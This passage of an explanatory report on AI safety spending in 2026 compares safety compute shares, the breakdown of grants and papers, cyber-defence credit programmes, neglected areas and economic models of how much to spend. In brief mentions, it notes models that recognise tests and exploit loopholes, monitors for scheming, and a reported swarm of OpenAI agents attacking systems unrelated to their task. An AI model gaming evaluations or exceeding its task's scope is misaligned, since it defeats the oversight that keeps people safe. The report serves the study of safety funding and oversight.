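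Long-term contracts also make yearly spending on AI look larger than it is. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, but only $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. Comparing a year's safety research with the full $895 billion would make safety's share look about thirteen times too small.

Developers' current spending is a better guide to what they could afford. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (Digitec). Compute alone cost the company about $770 million a week. At that rate, the money that governments and donors gave to AI safety in 2026 would have paid Anthropic's computing bill for one to two and a half weeks.

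The developers' safety compute in the table is 0.7 to 4.6 percent of their estimated $179 billion in compute spending. That range mostly repeats the percentages assumed for the four companies that publish nothing, so it isn't independent evidence of how much the developers care about safety.

### Which comparison to use

Changing the denominator can change the percentage far more than any plausible error in measuring safety research. Anthropic's safety research probably used about $220 million of compute in the second quarter of 2026, if research took 66 percent of the company's compute. The table shows that amount as a percentage of four totals, the last of which is half of McKinsey's figure for the first six months of the year.

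| Denominator | Amount in the quarter | Safety's share | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's research compute | $3.67 billion | 6% | Is safety research keeping up with capability research? |
| All of Anthropic's compute | $5.56 billion | 4% | How much of its capacity does the company give to safety? |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | $10.6 billion | 2% | How heavily does safety compute weigh on the company's budget? |
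| Investment in AI infrastructure and models | $192 billion | 0.1% | How big is one company's safety research beside the whole AI boom? |

The 6 percent and the 0.1 percent are both correct figures for the same research, measured against different totals. A company that wanted to look responsible would quote the first, and a critic would quote the second. Either can mislead readers if the total is left out, as it was in Ghaffary's report. A reader who applied the 6 percent to all $5.56 billion would get $334 million, about 50 percent more than the estimate of $220 million.

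The best measure of a developer's priorities is safety's share of its research compute. Safety's share of all the company's compute could rise just because sales fell. But total compute is useful for deciding where more safety compute could come from, since a developer can take it from serving customers as well as from capability research.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company could disclose. In it, 64 of every 100 units of compute go to capability research, 4 to research that doesn't advance capabilities, 4 to filters that check for misuse and 21 to customers, including 2 units of customer use that later feed into training. The other 7 are idle. Research that doesn't advance capabilities makes up 4 percent of all compute, 4.3 percent of the compute in use and 5.9 percent of research compute. Adding the filters would raise the share of all compute to 8 percent.

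Gan models a developer that splits its compute differently, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Safety gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute. Gan assumed this split rather than measuring it, so it isn't evidence of what companies do.

Comparing safety spending with infrastructure investment is the weakest way to judge any one company's conduct. Anthropic doesn't control what Meta spends on data centres, and safety's share would fall if Meta built another one. The comparison also sets a year of research against buildings and chips that companies will use for several years. It is more useful for showing what society could afford. Another $1 billion for safety, which a donor might think enormous, equals about half a day of capital spending by the five technology companies.

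## How are the resources divided among evaluation, alignment and security?

No major funder appears to publish a full breakdown of its spending on evaluation, alignment and security, but lists of grants, research teams and papers allow a rough estimate. Governments' own researchers mostly do evaluation, and developers' published safety research is mostly about alignment. The largest sums developers have promised to outsiders are for cyber defence, but nearly all of that is credit for the developers' own products.

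### Sorting grants by purpose

Anyone can estimate a breakdown from a funder's list of awards by assigning each award to its main purpose and reporting the doubtful cases separately. A workable rule is to classify each project by what it will produce. Evaluation covers measurements, alignment covers ways to make models behave as intended or to detect those that don't, and security, which here includes resilience, covers defences against attackers or pathogens.

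The AI Safety Fund's latest round is a good test, because the Frontier Model Forum has published the titles of all 11 projects.

| Recipient | Subject | Main purpose | Could also be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty AI | Automated attacks on models to find biological risks | Evaluation | – |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Evaluation | – |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Evaluation | – |
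| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI | Evaluation | Security |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a human uplift study | Evaluation | Security |
| University of Illinois | Cyber risks of agents that operate a computer | Evaluation | Security |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming | Alignment | – |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Alignment | – |
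| California Institute of Technology | Detection of disguised biological threats | Security | – |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers | Doubtful | Evaluation or security |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | Doubtful | Evaluation or alignment |

A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with help from AI. "ICS" in the Nemesys project's title probably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power plants and factories.

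By this count, six of the 11 projects are evaluation, two are alignment, one is security and two are doubtful. Evaluation would have only three projects if the three cyber projects counted as security instead, and eight if both doubtful projects counted as evaluation. Alignment has two or three, however the doubtful cases are settled.

The fund has published a total of more than $5 million, but not the amount for each project. If all the grants were the same size, the six evaluation projects would have received about $2.7 million. But an uplift study could cost several times as much as a study of how AI agents punish one another, because it may require recruiting and paying dozens of participants. So evaluation may well have received a larger share of the money than of the grants.

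The round also reflects the fund's calls for proposals, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of agents, and synthetic content (text, images and other material made by AI). None of the calls was explicitly for alignment research, and none of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content. The fund's first grants went to evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps to show whether a model could assist somebody with dangerous work on viruses (described in the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*).

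The fund's grants are poor evidence of what its corporate backers value. Part of the fund's stated purpose is to enable independent, standardised evaluation, and while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can do alignment research themselves, they need outsiders to test their models independently.

Classifying whole organisations gives a less accurate breakdown than classifying grants. A 2025 list of technical safety organisations counted 645 people and gave each organisation a single category. All 50 people listed at Britain's AI Security Institute came under evaluation, and all 40 listed at Anthropic came under interpretability, although both organisations also do alignment research. Companies in the AI security category had only 21 people, about 3 percent of the total. This figure greatly understates security work as a whole, because the list leaves out the staff who protect large developers'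 networks.

### What governments pay for

The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas, with a question for each. Four of the questions mainly require measurement: how much AI can help with cyberattacks, how well current protections prevent misuse, how capable systems are of evading control, and how AI could influence people's views. Two other areas are alignment and control (overseeing AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned). The seventh is society's resilience.

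The AI Security Institute does not say how many people work on each of its seven areas, so four of them could account for 30 percent of its staff or 90 percent. It also withholds the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The unpublished part probably includes more testing of weapons-related abilities than alignment theory, in which case the public list understates the amount of evaluation work.

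The American centre, CAISI, is easier to classify because the funding increase the president requested for it would go to testing and evaluation, with no separate programme for alignment.

Governments have two reasons to prefer evaluation and security. First, a minister needs to know what a new model can do now to decide whether to warn hospitals about it, while alignment research may take years to produce anything usable. Second, governments have knowledge that universities lack, such as how foreign spies break into networks or which steps in building a weapon are hardest. They could then leave alignment to developers, who can train large models, and to donors, who can wait longer for results.

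This explanation fits the United States fairly well. CAISI runs tests, and the defence agency DARPA has mostly funded work on attackers and faulty software. The National Science Foundation's $20 million programme for demonstrably safe systems is closer to alignment, but it is a small exception.

In Britain the explanation fits only the government's own researchers. The £27 million Alignment Project is by definition for alignment. The institute's seed grants for resilience total at most £4 million, and its Challenge Fund, which partly concerns attempts to bypass models' protections, is worth £5 million. Alignment therefore gets three-quarters of the £36 million in these three programmes. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is arguably alignment too, because it aims to guarantee that an AI system stays within set limits. Including it raises alignment's share to about nine-tenths. Some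 of this money is private, but a government institute runs the Alignment Project and a government agency runs Safeguarded AI.

The British government can't easily give 60 university teams secret information about weapons or early access to unreleased models, so its own staff do the testing that requires them. Its grants can fund research that requires neither, such as mathematical work on a theory of how AI systems learn goals.

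Government expertise can help mitigate AI risks as well as test for them. In a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute describes a new team that will study how AI agents could cause harm. The team will draw on knowledge available only within government, especially from the national security community. It is also supposed to find practical measures that the British government is well placed to carry out, including against loss of control, a risk usually associated with alignment.

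Britain also launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024. Its members include Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast, two government departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Plexal, a partner in the laboratory. This roughly fits the explanation, because the agencies know how attackers work and have to defend the state against them.

### What foundations pay for

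Two of the four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, biological and cyber resilience, belong under security. The biological work will include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and the cyber work will concentrate on organisations that can't afford good defences, according to Zaremba. The third area, model safety, covers both evaluation and alignment. The fourth, AI's effects on young people, fits none of the three categories.

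The foundation has not published how it divides the money among the areas. If SecureBio's $17.2 million grant is part of the first $130 million, biological resilience accounts for at least 13 percent of that money.

Coefficient Giving's spending would be easier to sort, because it publishes most of its grants individually. Someone could apply the same rule to its 226 public AI safety grants from 2025 in perhaps a week. Its open calls for proposals would be a worse guide to its spending, since it usually finds grantees through its own research. Any breakdown would also need a category for courses and other training, whose students may become testers or alignment researchers five years later.

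Coefficient's grant to Resolution is almost entirely for alignment. Of the grant, $108 million is certain, and Resolution will receive the full $160 million if it meets all the conditions. Outsiders expect Coefficient to give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the grant would be 11 to 16 percent of that. A breakdown for 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to alignment's share in 2026.

### What developers publish

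Developers don't publish lists of internal projects, so outsiders have sorted their papers by category. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They chose the best of several categories for each paper after reading its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

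Enhancing human feedback was the largest category, with 39 percent of the papers. It covers better ways to train models on people's judgements, even when a model's work is too hard for people to judge well. Interpretability had 24 percent, robustness (making models cope with unusual or hostile inputs) 13 percent and safety evaluations 11 percent. No other category had more than 4 percent.

A larger count from 2026 used a language model to sort every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety and divided them among 17 topics. The table regroups both sets of papers. Interpretability has its own row because researchers use it both to test models and to learn how to correct them.

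| Type of work | Three developers, 2022 to 2024 | Conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment, without interpretability | 40 papers (50%) | 749 papers (32%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Evaluation, including red-teaming | 9 (11%) | 341 (15%) |
| Security, including robustness and filters | 12 (15%) | 500 (21%) |
| Other | 0 | 81 (3%) |

Alignment has the most papers in both columns, and well over half in each when interpretability is included. Evaluation's share is much less certain because 286 of its 341 conference papers are on red-teaming. Those papers could just as well count as security, since researchers attack a model partly to learn how to defend it. Moving them would cut evaluation's share to 2 percent and raise security's to 34 percent.

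The security row also leaves out research on preventing model theft and on using AI for cyber defence, which Delaney and colleagues treated as separate fields. On the other hand, some robustness research, such as teaching a driverless car to recognise an unfamiliar stop sign, has nothing to do with attackers.

Companies have a commercial reason to favour research on human feedback. Researchers first developed training on human preferences as a safety method, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods like this with near-term benefits, and to do less work on speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. Two companies could therefore publish the same number of papers on human feedback for different reasons, one to improve its product and the other to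 prepare for models whose output no person can check.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared company and university research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then used a model to assign each of these papers to one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, interpretability, or privacy and security.

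Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Google DeepMind also published a noticeable amount on privacy and security. Strauss and colleagues link this to its parent company's cloud business, which needs to convince customers that their data is safe.

Evaluation seems more prominent in these results than in Delaney and colleagues' study, where its share was 11 percent. Different definitions explain at least some of the gap. Strauss and colleagues' testing category includes ordinary performance benchmarks, so a paper that measures how well a model summarises documents could count. Delaney and colleagues counted only tests for large-scale dangers, such as a model's ability to design a biological weapon.

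Trends over time are even more sensitive to definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while the combined share for robustness, defence, threat modelling and methods for limiting what models can do rose from 18 to 60 percent. The count of 2,328 conference papers doesn't show the same shift towards security. Robustness to attacks was its largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

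Much of the disagreement is probably due to the small number of papers. The 2020 percentages in *Whose Safety?* are consistent with a total of 34 papers, including 19 on interpretability and six on robustness and defence. If so, reclassifying three papers would change a category's share by about 9 percentage points. The 2025 figures are based on far more research and are more useful than the apparent trend.

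### Free AI for cyber defenders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced several programmes to help people defend software and essential services. Both companies had models that were good at finding weaknesses in software, and they wanted defenders to fix those weaknesses before attackers got similar models.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The donations were for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went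 to the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In an early report, Anthropic described a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches, and a bank where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

In August Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. It will pay for patching weaknesses in widely used projects, for automating that work so that others can copy it, and for redesigns that protect a project against a whole class of attack. The announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), also explains how the company tries to keep attackers from using the same model. Some customers can use it only through a security product that returns a finished result, such as a suggested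 patch, so they can't ask the model to write an attack.

In September, OpenAI made a much larger promise of $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The programme is for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months, starting in the United States.

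| Programme | Announced | Credits or subsidised access | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation | January 2026 | – | $1.5 million over two years |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | By April 2026 | $10 million | – |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Up to $100 million | $4 million |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | August 2026 | $35 million | – |
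| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion, including training and support | – |

The credits and subsidies add up to about $1.15 billion, and the known cash to $5.5 million. Adding the $1.15 billion to the low estimate of $2.2 billion for all AI safety work in 2026 would raise that estimate by about half. But the credits pay for defenders to use finished products, not for new research. OpenAI's six-month period also runs into March 2027, so part of the billion belongs to next year.

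The stated value of these programmes probably exceeds what they cost the companies, as with other gifts in kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. Anthropic's $35 million fund would cost it only about $5 million in computing at the company's ratio of revenue to serving costs in the first half of 2026. The real cost could be higher because the most capable models may be more expensive to run.

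The credits may still be worth their full price to a defender. A small water utility could use them to check old control software that it could never have afforded to hire consultants to examine. If 5,000 organisations shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $200,000 of access, but many small utilities have nobody who could check the number of results this would produce. OpenAI recognises that access to a model isn't enough, and is working with an organisation that supports thousands of public bodies to test a programme of training and hands-on help.

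Staff time may become the bottleneck in open-source software too. Suppose AI tools find 10,000 real weaknesses in projects that volunteers maintain, and an engineer needs one working day to confirm and repair each. That is about 45 years of work for one person. At $150,000 a year, it would cost roughly $6.8 million, more than the $4 million in Glasswing donations. AI can write many of the patches, but Anthropic's security product requires a person to approve each one.

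Small cash gifts can therefore matter more than their size suggests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, welcomed the gift partly because the foundation had withdrawn an application for a National Science Foundation grant a few months earlier. Unlike credits, the money can pay for salaries and general running costs as well as security.

The boundary between support and sales is also unclear. OpenAI gives verified US government bodies half off its standard cyber-defence service, so an agency that uses $100,000 worth pays $50,000. An agency that would have paid full price anyway gains $50,000 for its defences, but if it would not have bought the service without the discount, OpenAI has gained a customer. OpenAI could report the $50,000 discount as support in both cases.

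OpenAI's promise is easier to check than most in this field because it has a six-month target. By March 2027 the company should be able to publish how much access defenders used, how much of it they paid for and how many weaknesses they fixed.

### Security costs that nobody reports

Programmes for outside defenders are probably much more visible than frontier developers' work to secure their own systems. A developer has to protect its model weights from hackers, foreign governments and dishonest employees. It may limit which staff can access the weights, require two people to approve a transfer, watch for unusual copying and run separate networks for its most valuable models.

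All of this reduces risk to the public. A thief who copied a model could remove its filters, retrain it to ignore its safety training and run it where the developer can't monitor it, so alignment research would no longer protect people from that copy.

A developer would pay for much of its model security even if its models were harmless, because competitors would still want to steal them. Developers include these costs in their general budgets for engineering, computing and buildings, so Anthropic's 6 percent safety share probably leaves out most of what it spends on guarding its models.

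One way to count security spending is to include only the extra cost of having dangerous models. If a developer spends $300 million a year on security and a software company of the same size would spend $200 million, that extra cost is $100 million. It would also be reasonable to count the full $300 million, because all of it helps keep the models from being stolen. Neither figure can be calculated from published accounts.

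Developers also have a good reason to keep details of their security spending secret. A thief could exploit the knowledge that a company spends very little on checking its employees. Delaney and colleagues note that the same concern can keep research unpublished. A company that publishes few security papers could therefore be neglecting security or taking it very seriously.

Regulators could avoid this problem by asking companies for the figures in confidence. But they would learn more from a description of the protections than from the total spent, because a company can spend a lot on security and still leave a badly protected copy of a model on a researcher's computer.

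### Which areas get too little attention?

Evidence about which areas are neglected comes mainly from counts of papers, analyses of companies' incentives and the opinions of people who hire researchers or give grants. Those opinions are weaker evidence than a representative survey of experts, since grantmakers naturally think the areas they have chosen deserve more attention.

Delaney and colleagues found three areas with few company papers in which they also expected little commercial pressure to do more. The first two were multi-agent safety and model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems that researchers build to behave badly, for example by deceiving their users, in order to test possible fixes. The third was safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs about what they will do.

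The three developers had published two papers on safety by design, one on model organisms and none on multi-agent safety. An area may have few or no papers because nobody has a promising idea, so these counts don't prove that the areas deserve more money. Delaney and colleagues left that question open and recommended weighing how likely each approach is to succeed.

Some funders have since started to fill these gaps. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others have offered up to $10 million for multi-agent research, and two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants concern groups of agents. Safeguarded AI is a large investment in safety by design. Model organisms still look neglected at the big conferences, where only five of the 2,328 safety papers were mainly about them. However, much of this work appears on company websites rather than at conferences.

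Research that might make a product less useful is also at a disadvantage. Delaney and colleagues give the example of limiting AI systems' tendency to seek power. A system that manages a supply chain has to plan far ahead and pursue its plans persistently, and a method that discouraged this could make it safer but harder to sell. Outside funding matters more for this work than for human feedback, which companies will pay for anyway.

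In the job advertisement for its new team, the AI Security Institute says models of how AI agents could cause harm are far less developed than those for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also says practical mitigations for agents are underexplored, especially outside traditional alignment and control research. The institute's alignment team said it chose the Alignment Project's topics partly because it thought the field underrated them.

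Other researchers think the whole field pays too little attention to harm from products already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched the companies' and universities' generative AI papers for subjects such as medical use, misinformation, finance and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers covered any of them. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as persuasion or flattery, and no paper from either group studied addiction.

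The 4 percent is a share of all research on generative AI, most of which isn't about safety. It corresponds to 67 papers when credit is divided among co-authors. The companies had 255 safety papers on the same basis, so if all 67 had been safety papers, they would have made up about a quarter of that total. Many were not, so the actual share is lower, but it could easily be well above 4 percent. The study also relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that discussed hospital patients without using one of them.

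*Brainrot* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about addiction with a different method, by examining the priorities of seven families of AI models and of papers at AI conferences. It found growing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but very little to addiction or to people losing skills because they rely on AI. The paper was written to argue that these risks are overlooked, so its choice of topics may have favoured that result, but the agreement with Strauss and colleagues makes the finding more believable.

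Part of this dispute is about which risks matter, and counting papers cannot settle that. A funder who fears an engineered pandemic will accept a shortage of research on flattery. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on young people is one of the few large programmes that could pay for studies of addiction.

### Can there be too much evaluation?

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not make the model safer. Critics of the emphasis on evaluation therefore worry that governments will end up with very good descriptions of problems that nobody knows how to solve.

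The strength of this objection depends on how many of the known faults developers can repair. Suppose testers find 80 percent of the dangerous faults in a set of models, and developers can repair 30 percent of those found. This removes 24 percent of all the dangerous faults. Finding 90 percent would raise the share removed to 27 percent, while repairing 40 percent, without better tests, would raise it to 32 percent. If developers could already repair almost every fault they knew about, improving the tests would be the better investment.

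Developers already have partial remedies for biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added protections to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A reliable remedy may not exist yet for a model that hides its intentions. A test result would then mostly be a reason to wait, which can be valuable if the developer is willing or a government can insist.

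Evaluation is also becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A funder who pays for more of the same tests may get less assurance each year. Research on whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested would help, and much of it could count as either evaluation or alignment.

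Delaney and colleagues defend public spending on evaluation even though companies do a lot of it themselves. A company has a reason to design tests its models will pass, and an outside firm that depends on the company for work has a reason to make its tests easy too. An alignment method, by contrast, is useful whoever invented it, if someone independent has checked that it works.

Some of the most useful evaluation work tests safeguards. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of biological AI models that anyone can download. Developers had hoped to make such models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The institute found that this worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that people might be able to undo it by training the model further. Developers who relied on filtering alone now have a reason to look for a second protection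 before releasing a model, because they cannot recall it once people have downloaded it.

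## How much should be spent on safety, and what should be given up for it?

Proposals for how much to devote to safety include at least a third of AI research budgets, a quarter of a frontier developer's compute and at least 1 percent of GDP. Each would be several times what safety gets now. Only the GDP figure comes from a calculation, which depends on guesses about how large the risk is and how much of it money could remove, while the others are judgements. A large increase would also have to take resources from other uses, mostly compute for serving customers or making models more capable. Some of the increase might pay for capability research relabelled as safety.

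### The proposed targets

Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is at least one dollar for every two spent on other research. The figure is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

Anthropic measured safety's share of its research compute at 6 percent, so it would need more than five times as much safety compute to reach a third. On the middle estimate for the second quarter of 2026, that would mean an increase from $220 million to about $1.2 billion. The gap may be smaller, because "ethical use" could include work that Anthropic did not count as safety.

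*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the figure of a quarter as an example. The group models what would happen if the rules began once AI could fully automate software engineering. Frontier developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

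This plan aims to slow AI as much as to fund safety. A developer that now gives half its compute to capability research would have to cut that research by nine-tenths. Safety would get 25 percent of all compute but five-sixths of research compute, so the plan is much more demanding than the target of a third. AI Futures Project modelled how far the two minimums would slow progress, but it chose the percentages by judgement. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent.

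In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but does not say what share of money or compute should go to safety. One reason he gives for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Another is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

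Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too poor at deceiving people and acting coherently to be worth studying for these dangers. Today's models are good enough at both that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Extra time can increase total safety funding even if safety's share stays the same. If safety research keeps 6 percent of research compute and a dangerous capability arrives in two years instead of one, safety researchers will have used at least twice as much compute by then. They will also have had more time to learn from one experiment before designing the next, which more chips can't provide. But a slowdown with no minimum for safety research would let a company use the extra time to sell its existing models.

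Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the idea of slowing down. Agreeing is easy while nobody has to slow down alone, and a coordinated slowdown would suit Anthropic, which has one of the strongest models. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei also revealed a training delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

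| Proposal | Target | Share of what | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Judgement |
| Charles Jones, 2025 | At least 1% a year in most scenarios | GDP | Calculation with assumed inputs |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 25%, starting near 5% | All of a frontier developer's compute | Judgement |
| Amodei, September 2026 | An extra year or two | No share given | Judgement |

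### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as high, according to Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. He does not claim that the Covid response was the right size, so the main argument rests on the value that governments put on a life.

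American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it.

But no amount of spending is certain to remove the whole risk. Jones therefore multiplies the risk and the value of life by a measure of how well spending works:

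*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend. The first 0.01 means that raising spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, which Jones considers a cautious assumption. The second 0.01 is a 1 percent risk of extinction. The 180 is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of about $56,000. The result is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

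In a fuller version, each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. Jones assumes that money could remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, the best amount falls to 8.3 percent. Jones also ran simulations with many different assumptions. The best amount averaged just over 8 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations.

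In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the risk is low and research does little to reduce it. With Jones's main assumptions, the first dollar spent on research reduces risk by an amount worth roughly $3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that reduction is worth 30 cents, and the dollar would be better spent on something else. Somebody who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can therefore accept Jones's economics and still want to spend nothing.

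Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk, and Jones admitted in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that the exact right amount to spend is unknown. Jones's calculation is more useful for answering the objection that spending on extinction risk only makes sense for people who care greatly about distant generations, because it counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

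One percent of US GDP is roughly $310 billion, about 30 to 140 times the estimated spending for the whole field in 2026. Jones's work therefore supports spending much more than is spent now, provided that the risk is not tiny and the money does some good. It can't show whether the field could use $310 billion, or even $30 billion.

### Gan's model of a compute budget

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied how a single developer should divide its compute. In the scenario, the developer starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, while its total compute doubles every six months.

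The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. If the developer halved capability's share of compute, research at any given date would therefore run at about 71 percent of the speed it would otherwise have had. The 18 months would become 22.1 months, because growth in compute would make up for part of the cut.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Half of that danger comes from the passage of time, because a capable model has new chances to cause harm every month. The other half comes from steps up in capability, however quickly the developer takes them. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the danger that comes from time unless safety research makes those months less risky.

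Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan assumes that researchers gain knowledge at this speed:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

The first half needs no compute set aside for safety, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The second half has diminishing returns. When safety gets 5 percent of compute, the speed of learning is 1. At 10 percent, it is ½ + ½ × √2, or about 1.21, so doubling the compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

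| Safety's share of compute | Learning speed | Danger after 12 months, compared with no safety knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.00 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 29% |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 25% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from Gan's formulas. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent lowers the remaining danger by seven percentage points, while raising it from 14.8 to 25 percent takes about twice as much additional compute and lowers the danger by six points.

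In Gan's main example, the compute for extra safety research comes from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, safety research rises to 14.8 percent and the customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it during the 18 months, because they give up the least useful work first. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

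Better timing would lower the chance of catastrophe further, to 51 percent, for the same total loss to customers. The developer would start with more than a third of its compute devoted to safety and return to 5 percent once capability was halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects throughout later development, and customers lose less early on, when the developer has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

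Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from AI Futures Project, which chose it "for the sake of example". In the same example, careful regulation lowers the chance to 40 percent. Gan treated that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall from 75 to 58 percent therefore follows from those judgements and isn't evidence for them.

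The gain can almost disappear with other inputs. In one pessimistic case, safety research is much less productive, applies only partly to stronger models and also speeds up capability research. Nearly the same division of compute then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 98.6 to 98.1 percent.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Taking compute from customers doesn't delay capability research, but taking one percentage point from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. That delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, so in Gan's main example a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers.

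The delay also harms customers. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the compute that will become available when capability research finishes. If customers could use all of that compute at once, the wait would be a large loss to them, and the compute for safety should come from their share. If they could use none of it, the compute for safety should come from capability research. The best constant division in that case is 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, with a 55 percent chance of catastrophe.

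Several changes reverse the answer:

- **A larger research share.** When capability research has more than about 64 percent of compute, losing a point hardly slows it, and it should pay however much customers could use.
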